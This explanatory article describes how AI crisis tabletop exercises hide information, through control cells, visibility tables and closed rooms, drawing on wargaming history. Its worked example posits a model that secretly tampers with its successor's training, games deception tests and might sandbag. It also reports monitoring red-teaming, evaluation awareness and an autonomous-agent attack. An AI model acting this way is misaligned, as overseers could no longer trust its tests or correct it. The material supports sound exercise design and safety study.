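# Secret information, fog of war and control cells in AI crisis exercises

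## What are closed games, double-blind games and control cells?

An AI crisis exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency that involves artificial intelligence. It is usually a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation in which players take the roles of AI companies, governments, the public and sometimes the AI system itself, and decide how to respond to a scenario. In a real emergency, the people in charge lack much of the information they want, and some of what they have is wrong. To reproduce this, designers hide facts from some of the players, using methods that come mostly from military wargaming, where they are about two hundred years old.

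The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which the players' decisions change the course of events, and events in turn change what the players must decide. Businesses and emergency services also use wargames, which need not involve war. A tabletop exercise isn't always a wargame, because a group can talk through a scenario with no opponent and no consequences. Rex Brynen, a McGill University professor whom the ministry quotes, insists on distinguishing such discussions from games. Hiding facts matters most when decisions have consequences, because players can then lose something by not knowing those facts.

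### Players, control and a single turn

McHugh (1966), in *Fundamentals of War Gaming*, a textbook for the US Naval War College, described players as people who make the decisions they would make if their imaginary forces were real. He compared the control group to an "all-seeing, all-knowing, strictly impartial deity". This group is now usually called the control cell. It consists of the organisers who run the exercise, know the full truth and decide outcomes. Some organisers call it "control", "the umpires" or "the white cell", but the British Ministry of Defence's white cell consists of players who represent diplomats, aid agencies and international bodies. A facilitator is an individual who runs play, and in a small exercise one facilitator may be the whole control cell. The ground truth is the state of the simulated world as the control cell records it, regardless of what the players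 believe.

Suppose an AI lab has trained a much stronger model than any it has announced, and one team plays the lab while another plays the government. A turn then goes roughly as Jones (1985) described in *On Free-Form Gaming*, after some thirty years of crisis games at RAND, the American research institute. The control cell gives each team a written account of its situation. The lab's account describes the new model, while the government's mentions only that the lab is renting far more computing power than its public products need. The game clock stops while the teams discuss their options separately. The lab decides to keep quiet and use the model for its own research. The government decides to demand the lab's safety test results. Both teams submit their written moves at the same time, so neither sits idle while the other deliberates.

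The control cell now works out how much the research speeds up, what foreign governments and the press do, and which of these things each team would find out. It writes two new accounts and the next turn starts. After the last turn, the organisers hold a debrief, where they reveal the hidden facts and everyone compares them with what the players believed. Bloomfield (1959) wrote in *Political Gaming* that practically everyone who had taken part in the early political games thought the debrief was perhaps the most valuable part.

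### Who sees what

In an open game, all players see the same situation and hear one another's moves. For example, if the control cell announces that the lab secretly has a stronger model, the people playing the government hear it too and must act as though they hadn't. McHugh acknowledged that an open game needs only one room, one map and fewer staff, but gives up the realistic flow of partial information. Players who know about the model will also find it hard to write the letter that an official unaware of it would write.

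In a closed game, each team gets only the information that the control cell gives it. McHugh called this the usual type of military game. A game can also be partly closed. Wargame Developments, a society of wargame designers, gives the example of a map that shows players where every enemy unit is but hides the units' strengths underneath the counters. The AI equivalent would be a government that knows the lab has an unreleased model but does not know how capable it is.

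A double-blind game is a closed game in which neither side can see the other's position. For example, the government may not know about the lab's model, and the lab may not know that the government has an informant on its staff. The term has an unrelated meaning in medical research. In *Simulating the Fog of War*, Setear (1989) applied the term to board games that have no referee and rely on separate maps, a search procedure and the players' honesty. In some of these, such as *Midway*, players don't know where the enemy's ships are but learn their strength once a search finds them. In others, such as *Normandy Campaign*, players can see where the enemy is but not how strong it is. Both kinds are slow to play.

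The number of sides in a game is separate from who sees what. A game with two opposing teams is two-sided, and McHugh called anything with more than two multi-sided. In the one-sided form relevant to crisis exercises, the control cell plays the opposition, so every player belongs to the government and the organisers speak for the lab. The lab can still have a secret, but the game cannot be double-blind because there is no second team to hide information from. Setear described refereeing a one-sided game about a NATO division. The commander used every available intelligence asset to look for the Soviet advance, but kept searching a sector or two behind it and eventually found a battalion of tanks at his own headquarters. Setear could see this coming. McHugh's reservation about one-sided games is that the control cell is not trying to win, so no opponent exploits the players' every mistake.

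Members of a single team can also keep secrets from each other. Wargame Developments describes a committee game in which the war planners of an imaginary country each had private instructions to win the leading role for their own service. They withheld information that the others needed, and wanted agreement so badly that they passed a plan with fatal defects.

### From the Kriegsspiel to the crisis game

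The ancestor of all these games is the *Kriegsspiel* (German for "wargame"), which the Prussian army adopted in 1824. Its designer, Lieutenant Georg von Reisswitz, had taken over the project from his father. His most important addition was an umpire. Players wrote orders as they would to real troops, and only the umpire moved the pieces, based on how he thought soldiers would understand and carry out the orders. He placed troops on the map only if the enemy could see them, and kept track of the rest in his head. Officers on the same side also sent each other messages through him, and he could hold a message back for a turn or two, lose it, or give it to the enemy. Wargame Developments says the two sides sat in separate rooms with the umpire in a third, but other accounts put everyone around one map.

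The rules became so complicated that too few officers were willing to learn them. In 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping them and letting the umpire decide everything by judgment. The game kept its umpire and its concealed information.

Politics entered war gaming later. Bloomfield, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), relayed evidence that the German military academy was holding joint military and political games in the early 1930s, and that Japanese planners gamed their attack on the United States in the summer of 1941. In America the work began at RAND. Goldhamer and Speier (1959) reported in *Some Observations on Political Gaming* that RAND's Social Science Division had spent five years on it. According to Jones, the economist Thomas Schelling developed a version that combined diplomacy and military force because the war games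 of the day ignored politics and the political games ignored armies. Bloomfield wrote that RAND's political games had two groups of organisers: umpires, who ruled on whether a written move was plausible, and a "nature" team, who invented new events and livened up play when it slowed.

MIT's first game, in 1958, had ten teams that were not kept well apart. Foreign ministers walked in and out of one another's offices and negotiated faster than any real diplomat could. The second game, in September 1960, was much more tightly closed. *The Political Exercise* (Bloomfield, 1961) describes two teams of seven, one American and one Soviet, facing a revolt against a pro-Western government and having no direct contact with each other. They sent everything in writing through a control group of two umpires and five consultants, with Soviet messages on red paper and American ones on blue. The control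 group played the rest of the world and wrote the intelligence reports. Its umpires could leak a team's secrets where a leak was plausible, and for most of the game they had observers in both team rooms. Bloomfield counted the misunderstandings between the teams among the most intriguing results, and worried that streamlining the game any further would eliminate them.

### Fog of war, and facts that nobody has decided

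"Fog of war" is the military term for the uncertainty in which commanders have to act. Setear traced it to four sources. The first is the enemy, whose intentions, location and strength a commander has to guess. At Waterloo, for example, Napoleon could not tell whether the men in the woods were his own reinforcements or the Prussians. The second is the environment, meaning weather and terrain. The third is the commander's own forces, who fail to report what they know and fail to follow orders. The fourth is what Setear called the laws of war, meaning the relationships between time, distance, weapons and men, such as how far a corps can march in a day or how many unescorted bombers the fighters will shoot down. Peacetime tests are a poor way to answer such questions, and Setear complained that board game designers almost universally ignore them.

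Setear had battles in mind, but the scheme also fits the AI lab fairly well. The government is unsure what the lab has and what the lab wants. A shortage of electricity or chips may disrupt everyone's plans. The lab's chief executive may not know that an engineer has copied the model's files. Neither team knows how much faster research goes once a stronger model is doing it, which is uncertainty about how the world works. Separate rooms and sealed orders don't create this last uncertainty, because no player has the answer to hide.

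The control cell may not have the hidden information either. Setear writes that a referee guards information known "only to one side (or to neither)". Some facts that neither side knows are fixed before play begins. In the board game *Panzergruppe Guderian*, each Soviet unit starts with a question mark face up and its strength printed on the back, and neither player learns the strength until combat. Other facts are settled only during play, when an umpire rolls a die or simply makes up the answer. McHugh imagined a torpedo with an 80 per cent chance of hitting a destroyer. The die roll is a miss, but the director overrules it because "it will make a better game if that destroyer is sunk". Bloomfield's umpires did something similar in 1960. Both teams were avoiding the military confrontation that the organisers wanted to study, so overnight the umpires moved the clock forward and presented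 each team with a position that had badly eroded.

The existence of the lab's stronger model is a hidden fact. The lab team and the control cell know it, and a spy could find it out. Whether the model can break into a bank's network may be an undecided fact, if the lab has not tested it and the organisers have written nothing down. The debrief can show whether a report on a hidden fact was right, but a report on an undecided fact is neither right nor wrong. Suppose the government commissions a test, the control cell improvises a reassuring result, and two turns later it adds a bank robbery to make the game more interesting. Nobody can say whether the test was mistaken, so a player who trusted it has learned nothing about when to trust tests. Organisers cannot settle everything in advance, but they can at least settle whatever the players will be able to test, spy on or ask about.

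### Who runs AI crisis exercises

Academics have been developing the AI game *Intelligence Rising* since 2019, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, has its own exercise. RAND's Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence) series simulates a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten of its sessions, which had 119 participants and featured an AI-generated virus. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila have worked with governments in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time play Cabinet members, while criminals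 exploit a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. These are one-sided games in McHugh's sense, because all the players are in one cabinet and the organisers supply the criminals.

Armed forces also hold AI exercises, though not always about a crisis that AI causes. In April 2026, 14 technology-company executives attended a half-day session at the Pentagon that was meant to speed up the use of AI agents in cyber defence, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026).

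*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were privately gaming out the public and political backlash after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. "Discuss" sounds more like a tabletop conversation than a game with opposing teams, but that is weak evidence. Curi does not describe any roles, rules or control cell, so it is unknown whether participants hide information from each other.

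## What can each party in an AI crisis not see?

Before organisers can hide a fact, they have to decide what is true, who knows it and when everyone else finds out. They can record these decisions in a visibility table, which lists the facts in a scenario and shows which players know each one, when they learn it and how accurately. Only the control cell sees the whole table. A facilitator writing the government's briefing for turn 3 can look up in the table what the government could know by then.

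The designer starts by writing each fact precisely enough to check, such as "The lab's unreleased model can finish research tasks that take a skilled person five days." If the fact were only "The lab has a powerful model", nobody could say afterwards whether a spy's report about it was accurate. The designer then asks how that fact could reach each party. The lab's safety staff work with the model every day, while a regulator may depend on a report that the law requires. A rival can study job adverts and chip orders, or send a spy.

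The designer fills each cell of the table with one of four entries. A party that has the fact from the start "knows" it. A party that will get the fact during play "learns late", and the designer writes down the turn. A party with only indirect clues "estimates", and the designer writes down its estimate, right or wrong. A party with no clues, or one that has never thought to ask, is "unaware".

### A worked example

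In the earlier example of the AI lab with the secret model, suppose the exercise lasts six one-month turns and the lab has a rival in another country. All the figures are fictional.

| What is true | The AI | Lab leaders | Lab's safety staff | Lab's government | Rival lab | Rival government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: the unreleased model can do five-day research tasks | Knows | Knows | Knows | Estimates two days | Learns late (turn 4) | Learns late (turn 3) | Estimates one day |
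| Lead: the rival lab is four months behind | Estimates eight months | Estimates eight months | Estimates eight months | Estimates two months | Learns late (turn 4) | Learns late (turn 3) | Estimates no lead |
| Theft: the rival government copies the model's weights in turn 2 | Learns late (turn 3) | Learns late (turn 5) | Learns late (turn 5) | Learns late (turn 4) | Learns late (turn 4) | Knows | Unaware |
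| Safety tests: the model failed 2 of 400 deception tests, then passed all 400 after retraining | Estimates that it passed | Learns late (turn 2) | Knows | Learns late (turn 4) | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |
| Disposition: the model tampers with its successor's training when it thinks nobody is checking | Knows | Estimates safe | Estimates probably safe | Estimates safe (from turn 4) | Unaware | Unaware | Unaware |

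The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it, so the theft affects other rows. By turn 3 the rival government has tried out its copy and compared it with its own lab's best model, so it knows both the stolen model's capability and the first lab's lead. On turn 4 it passes the copy to its lab, the four-month gap disappears, and the control cell has to change the ground truth. The first lab's leaders keep planning around an eight-month lead until they discover the theft on turn 5.

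Their estimate of the lead was wrong even before the theft. A lead is the gap between two labs' best models, and when both labs keep those models secret, each knows only how capable its own is.

The turn numbers in the table apply only if nobody intervenes. For example, the AI processes the lab's server logs and notices the copying on turn 3. If the person playing the AI reports it, the lab finds out two turns early. The lab's government learns of the theft from its own spies on turn 4 and may or may not warn the lab. Separate rooms and private messages stop this information from spreading by accident, but players can still share it deliberately, so a facilitator has to update the table after every turn.

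An exercise can use all seven columns without having seven teams. If everyone plays a member of one cabinet, the organisers write player briefings only from the government's column. They still need the other columns to work out what the lab and the foreign power would do.

### How much do outsiders know about unreleased models?

Real labs have models that the public cannot use. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave outside evaluators access to their most capable internal models, according to the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI systems. An exercise set in the present should therefore not treat the existence of a stronger internal model as a shocking secret, though outsiders lack a good idea of how strong it is.

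Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates how large that gap can be. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was compatible with all this, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3.

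The difference matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A designer can reproduce this by giving the government an estimate just below the level at which it plans to act.

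The episode also shows that a lab's own entries shouldn't all be "knows". Anthropic can measure whether a model completes a given task, but it is harder to establish how much the model speeds up research as a whole. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. If the capability row were about research speed, the lab leaders' entry should be "estimates".

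Outsiders who lack test results often look at computing power instead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

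An analyst who estimates a model's capability from compute can thus make two errors that partly cancel out, by overestimating how much computing a lab used and underestimating what the lab got for it. Outsiders can also guess too high. The government in the worked example could just as reasonably believe that the model handles eight-day tasks, and might then overreact.

### What does the law bring to light, and when?

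Two American state laws give governments and the public some information that they would otherwise have to guess. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and limit serious risks. After a critical safety incident, a developer has 15 days to report it in California and will have 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The California law also protects whistleblowers, through whom the government can learn what a developer's safety staff know.

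With monthly turns, both deadlines fall within a single turn, so the exercise doesn't capture the difference between them. With daily turns, New York would hear on turn 4, and California might not hear before the game ended.

What counts as an incident matters more than the deadline. Under California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The quiet theft in the table would not qualify, so the lab could discover it on turn 5 and keep it secret without breaking any reporting duty under this law. The law does cover a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the lab in the table has discovered nothing about its model's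 disposition, so it has nothing to report.

SB 53 also gives the state information about models that are still inside the lab. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Because the summaries go to a state office, a designer shouldn't assume that the president has been briefed on them. The law applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. On Kaplan's figures, that would exclude most of the Claude models of 2026, unless the state counts operations differently.

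### Evaluators who know more than they can publish

The table has no column for outside evaluators, but an exercise set in late 2026 probably needs one. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six received company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

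Three weeks later METR published its assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

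Some reports are redacted more lightly. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6 and counted five redacted passages, four to protect intellectual property and one to protect public safety. The reviewers thought publishing these passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without informing the public much. The two reviews give an exercise designer a realistic range for how much to redact, but they are poor evidence that secrecy is increasing because they dealt with different subjects.

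OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named four research organisations as embedded assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Critics told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*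 (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

An evaluator in an exercise needs two entries for each fact, one for what they know and one for what they may tell others. Suppose an evaluator has read the private risk report and the government has read only the public one. If the evaluator writes that the risk is low but cannot share most of the reasons, the government has to decide whether to believe the evaluator without seeing them.

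METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research and found its evidence inadequate to support the conclusion of very low risk. Based on the report alone, the reviewers would probably have disagreed with that conclusion. They agreed because of later evidence, including METR's own evaluations. A government player who has only the lab's report could therefore reason well and still reach the opposite conclusion from the evaluator.

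An evaluator player also needs information to request. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in October 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. The control cell can prepare a few documents and improvise the interviews, as long as the answers match the table.

### The secret that the lab itself may not know

In most wargames, a side that hides something knows what it is hiding. An admiral, for example, knows the location of ships that don't appear on the enemy's map. Similarly, an AI lab can learn how capable its model is by giving it research tasks and marking the results, without telling anyone.

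Tests may not reveal a model's disposition, meaning what it would in fact try to do. The lab in the table wants to know how its model behaves when the model thinks nobody is checking, but a model that recognises a test may behave well because it is a test. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limits of testing a finished model shortly before release. Such tests also come too late for risks that arise during training or while the lab is using the model internally. After OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Apollo argued that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

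The lab's own tests may also be poor, a possibility OpenAI has let outsiders examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* proposed a six-week pilot to check how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Monitoring has gaps too. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports that two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to watch its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, but it has since started to.

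This evidence shows that a lab can lack the means to tell whether its models have a bad disposition, which is enough to justify writing "estimates" in its cells. It doesn't show that OpenAI's models have one. Researchers also take the particular disposition in the table seriously. Apollo Research's team of six is spending four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

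Lab leaders and safety staff get separate columns mainly because of this row. The staff know about the two early failures and worry that retraining taught the model to spot the tests. The leaders first hear that the model passed 400 out of 400. When the government asks on turn 4, it gets the same figure with the lab's assurance. People further from the testing are more confident in the result, although nobody has lied.

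The rival lab is worse off because its government gave it the stolen weights on turn 4 but has no test results to pass on. The copy has the same disposition as the original, and the lab's leaders assume that a model they control will serve them. If both labs now use the model to train successors, both successors are at risk, and only the AI and the control cell know this.

Capability and disposition are not fully separate, because a model could deliberately do badly in tests and so hide its capability from the lab. A designer who wants to include this can change the lab's "knows" to "estimates". The AI's "knows" in the disposition row is also a simplification. The control cell chooses the disposition and tells the person playing the AI, who needs to know what to aim for. A real model may be unable to describe its own tendencies accurately.

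### Do governments always lag behind?

In the worked example, the lab's government gets most of its facts late or never. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar lag, based on 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* run between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams usually played two states and two technology companies, and in most games the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan. Some government players were still working on misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing large-scale job automation. The paper concludes that states and the public will keep catching up with the effects of the last generation of AI unless governments regulate the pace of progress or invest in anticipating what comes next.

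This is the judgement of three facilitators, based on games they had designed themselves, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. They built the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems for states unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that this happened. Facilitators had filled in documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and much of the other evidence comes from memory and reports written for clients. The games can support the narrower point that players who had the chance to act early usually didn't take it.

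The facilitators' view of the real world is better supported. They observed that AI research had become much more secretive over several years, and that anyone with only public information was likely to have a limited or flawed picture. They suggested rules requiring transparency, even if only towards government officials. The redactions of 2026 support their observation about secrecy. The evaluators' access shows that a lab can share information without making it public, although labs have given this access mainly to private organisations, not to the officials the facilitators had in mind.

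The delays in a visibility table are assumptions, and the designer should be able to defend each turn number. If every fact reaches the government two turns after it matters, the government will look slow however well its players perform. To check for this, the designer can rerun the scenario with a government that learns of the model on turn 1. If those players also wait until turn 4 to act, missing information did not cause the delay.

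## How do exercises keep one team's plans hidden from another?

A visibility table sets out who should know what, but players who share a room overhear each other and walk over to talk. Designers can limit this by anything from passing one player a note to putting each team in its own room and carrying all messages between teams. Stricter methods need more rooms, staff and time, so it makes sense to use the least secrecy that still protects the facts the exercise depends on.

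### From private notes to closed rooms

With private notes, everyone sits at one table and hears the same announcements, but the facilitator can hand a player a card that the others can't read, and players can hand back secret orders. The others can still see who got a card. An optional rule in *Intelligence Rising* avoids this problem. When teams have agreed a treaty on developing advanced AI, the facilitator secretly asks every party whether it will comply or try to cheat, so being asked doesn't suggest that a team is cheating. Cheating is easier if the teams put little effort into verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that few games had such a treaty, but that at least one team usually cheated in those that did. A facilitator can also avoid the problem with ordinary notes by giving every player one each turn, even if most of them contain nothing important.

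If teams hand in written orders at the same time, none of them can adjust its orders in response to another's. If the lab announced its move first, the government could change its own before speaking. Writing orders down also stops a team from changing its story afterwards. Wargame Developments describes a method for battle games in which a player sketches the positions of hidden troops before play and produces the sketch if there is a dispute, so the game doesn't need an umpire. But written orders stop being secret when someone reads them out. To keep an order secret for longer, the facilitator has to resolve it privately too, and then work out which of its consequences the other teams would notice.

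Teams also need somewhere to talk privately, and the corners of a room are the simplest option. Contrary Research uses corners and secret orders in a game for five teams: the United States, China, two AI labs, and a coalition of the EU, the UK and allied countries. Each of the six rounds covers about six months and starts with 30 seconds to read the same news on a shared screen. The teams then have two minutes to talk openly, two minutes to talk privately in corners, and two minutes to submit up to three actions on their own devices. An AI game master works out the results and sends each team private feedback. Teams see only their own scores, so they can bluff about how well they are doing. Each team also has a secret objective that nobody else learns until the end.

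When players talk privately in a corner of the room, the other teams can't hear them but can still see who is talking to whom. If the players for China and one of the labs spend their two minutes whispering, the other three teams know that those two have something to discuss. Online breakout rooms can hide the meeting too, sometimes even from the facilitator. Players in online games of *Intelligence Rising* held many parallel video chats and passed private messages, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it harder to keep track of the game world than when they ran the game in person. They didn't think this directly affected the stories that emerged.

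Wargame Developments also describes the back-to-back game, a halfway step towards separate rooms. Players sit in one room facing away from each other, each with a copy of the map, and the umpire adds to each map only the enemy units that player has spotted. In an AI exercise, the map could be a sheet on which each team records what it believes about every lab. Teams can't read each other's sheets, but they can hear each other.

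Separate rooms solve that problem, but someone then has to carry orders and results between them. In megagames, which usually have 50 to 150 players, a liaison umpire does this, turning what a team wants into terms the game can resolve and bringing back the result. Wargame Developments considers a good liaison umpire "priceless", while a bad one can ruin the game for everyone in that room. In an AI exercise, the lab's team might tell its liaison umpire to keep the new model quiet. The umpire has to find out whether they mean to hide it from the government, the press or most of the lab's own staff, because each is a different order with its own chance of failing.

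Liaison umpires can also give secrets away. An umpire who knows that a foreign power has stolen the model may look worried when the lab's team decides to skip its security review. The control cell can prevent this by telling liaison umpires only what their own team knows. But an umpire who doesn't know about the theft won't recognise a plan that would uncover it, so they have to report every plan to the control cell in detail.

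Players sometimes ignore the separation between teams, as the foreign ministers in MIT's 1958 game did. In *Intelligence Rising*, the Chinese government and the Chinese technology company effectively acted as one. Their players would spend most of a turn planning together around the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and hadn't told them to work together. A designer who wants a company to keep secrets from its own government has to give the company a reason, such as a project that the government would shut down.

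In fully closed play, as in MIT's 1960 game, every message goes through the control cell. This hides even the fact that two teams are in touch. The control cell has so much power over what players believe that players can be wrong about who their opponent is. Wargame Developments mentions games in which two players think they are fighting each other but are on the same side against an enemy run by the umpire.

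The remaining leaks come from the control cell. It may leak a secret on purpose or hand a letter to the wrong team. If it takes 20 minutes over an answer that usually takes five, the team will guess that something complicated has happened. Another disadvantage of closed play for AI exercises is that teams must write letters instead of phoning each other. This is fairly realistic for two hostile governments but unrealistic for a lab and a government in the same country, whose leaders could meet within the hour.

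### The secrecy rules of *Intelligence Rising*

*Intelligence Rising* falls somewhere in the middle of this range. In its first structured version, from 2019, each of the four teams chooses two "policy actions" a turn, which can be almost anything, and assigns its AI researchers to projects on a chart of possible technologies. The teams commit to their moves without knowing what the others are doing, and the facilitator resolves all the moves at once. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, a team can keep its policy actions or its research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. The two-action limit also forces teams to choose which issues to address, so a government that uses one action on an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety.

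The slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, add that at least one of the two actions must be public. Teams must also assign all their researchers every turn. They play the United States, China, Alphabet or Tencent, and go to their "headquarters" to plan. The facilitator resolves actions by rolling several six-sided dice, counting each 5 or 6 as a success. The game lasts four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each.

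A team can win by safely developing a transformative AI, or by raising its military, diplomatic, cyber or financial power three points above the next highest and keeping it there for a full turn. The other teams can use that turn to stop the leading team, but only if they have noticed its build-up, so keeping the build-up secret is very valuable.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't mention the public-action rule when they describe the game, and the slides are undated, so it is unclear how many of the 43 games used it.

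*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes earlier versions in which each turn had a phase for negotiation, one for private actions and one for public actions. The facilitator gave teams their results directly or in a "world update" at the start of the next turn. In one game, the three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. In the final update, multiple sources confirmed to the *New York Times* that someone had developed artificial general intelligence, but their confidence that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent. A facilitator can use press reports like this to reveal a secret without telling the other players how much of the story to believe.

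A later version in the same paper had eight players, two for each organisation, such as a company's chief executive and the head of its AI lab, who could in principle keep secrets from each other as well. The game now exists in five versions, including a board game and a free-form exercise for large groups, according to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Shahar Avin conceived the game. A typical exercise has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, with each round covering two years.

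### One turn and four briefings

The earlier example of the lab with the secret model can show how such rules work. Suppose four teams play the lab's leaders, the lab's government, the rival lab and the rival government. On turn 2, each team takes two policy actions, of which at least one must be public, and each lab assigns all its researchers. The lab has six and the rival lab three. The teams hand in their orders, and the facilitator rolls the dice and records the ground truth:

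| Team | Public orders | Secret orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Promise to publish a safety framework; put two researchers on a consumer product | Rent computing power in another company's name; put four researchers on a successor model | All succeed |
| Lab's government | Offer visas to foreign AI researchers | Spy on the rival government's AI programme | The visas attract applicants; the spying fails |
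| Rival lab | Cut prices; try to hire the lab's engineers; put three researchers on a consumer product | None | The price cut and the product succeed; the hiring fails |
| Rival government | Propose international talks on AI safety | Copy the weights of the lab's model | Both succeed |

The facilitator then reads everyone an announcement. The lab has promised a safety framework and improved its consumer product. Its government is offering visas to foreign AI researchers. The rival lab has cut its prices, launched a new product and approached several of the lab's engineers. The rival government has invited other countries to talks on AI safety.

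All of this is true, and none of it would alarm anyone. Each team also gets a private briefing:

| Team | Private briefing |
|---|---|
| Lab | You have the extra computing power, and the successor model is ahead of schedule. Your safety staff tell you that the current model failed 2 of 400 deception tests before retraining and has since passed all 400. |
| Lab's government | Your spies have found nothing new about the rival government's AI programme. |
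| Rival lab | Sales have risen since the price cut. None of the lab's engineers accepted your offers. |
| Rival government | You have a complete copy of the weights. Your engineers expect to have the model running next turn. |

The lab's briefing doesn't mention the theft. It also shouldn't include a sentence like "There is no sign of a break-in", because the lab's players haven't asked about one and would wonder why the facilitator had brought it up. Similarly, the government's briefing doesn't reveal whether the rival has a secret programme, so the government's players can't tell whether the spies failed or there was nothing to find.

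The rival lab isn't told that its own government has the weights. If the two teams sit together, the lab will probably find out within minutes, two turns before the government is due to pass on the copy. The facilitator can either keep the teams apart or accept the early disclosure and change the visibility table.

How the facilitator delivers briefings can also reveal which team has a secret. If the facilitator spends ten minutes with the rival government and one minute with everyone else, the other players can tell that the rival government has the important secret. Handing out written briefings of similar length at the same time avoids this.

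### What can players learn from silence?

The lab's government can learn about secret actions from the announcement alone. If every team has to take two policy actions, the lab took one in secret, because it announced only one. The rival lab announced two, so it took none in secret. If the government also knows that the lab has six researchers and sees only two in the news, it can conclude that the other four are working on something the lab doesn't want to discuss.

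But the government can't tell what developers are working on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that developers may keep even safety research private, because publishing it could reveal how to make models more capable. A government could therefore seize a careful lab by assuming the worst, or miss the successor model by assuming the best. Avin and colleagues designed the structured game partly to explore this problem, including why players hide projects and how others respond when they suspect it.

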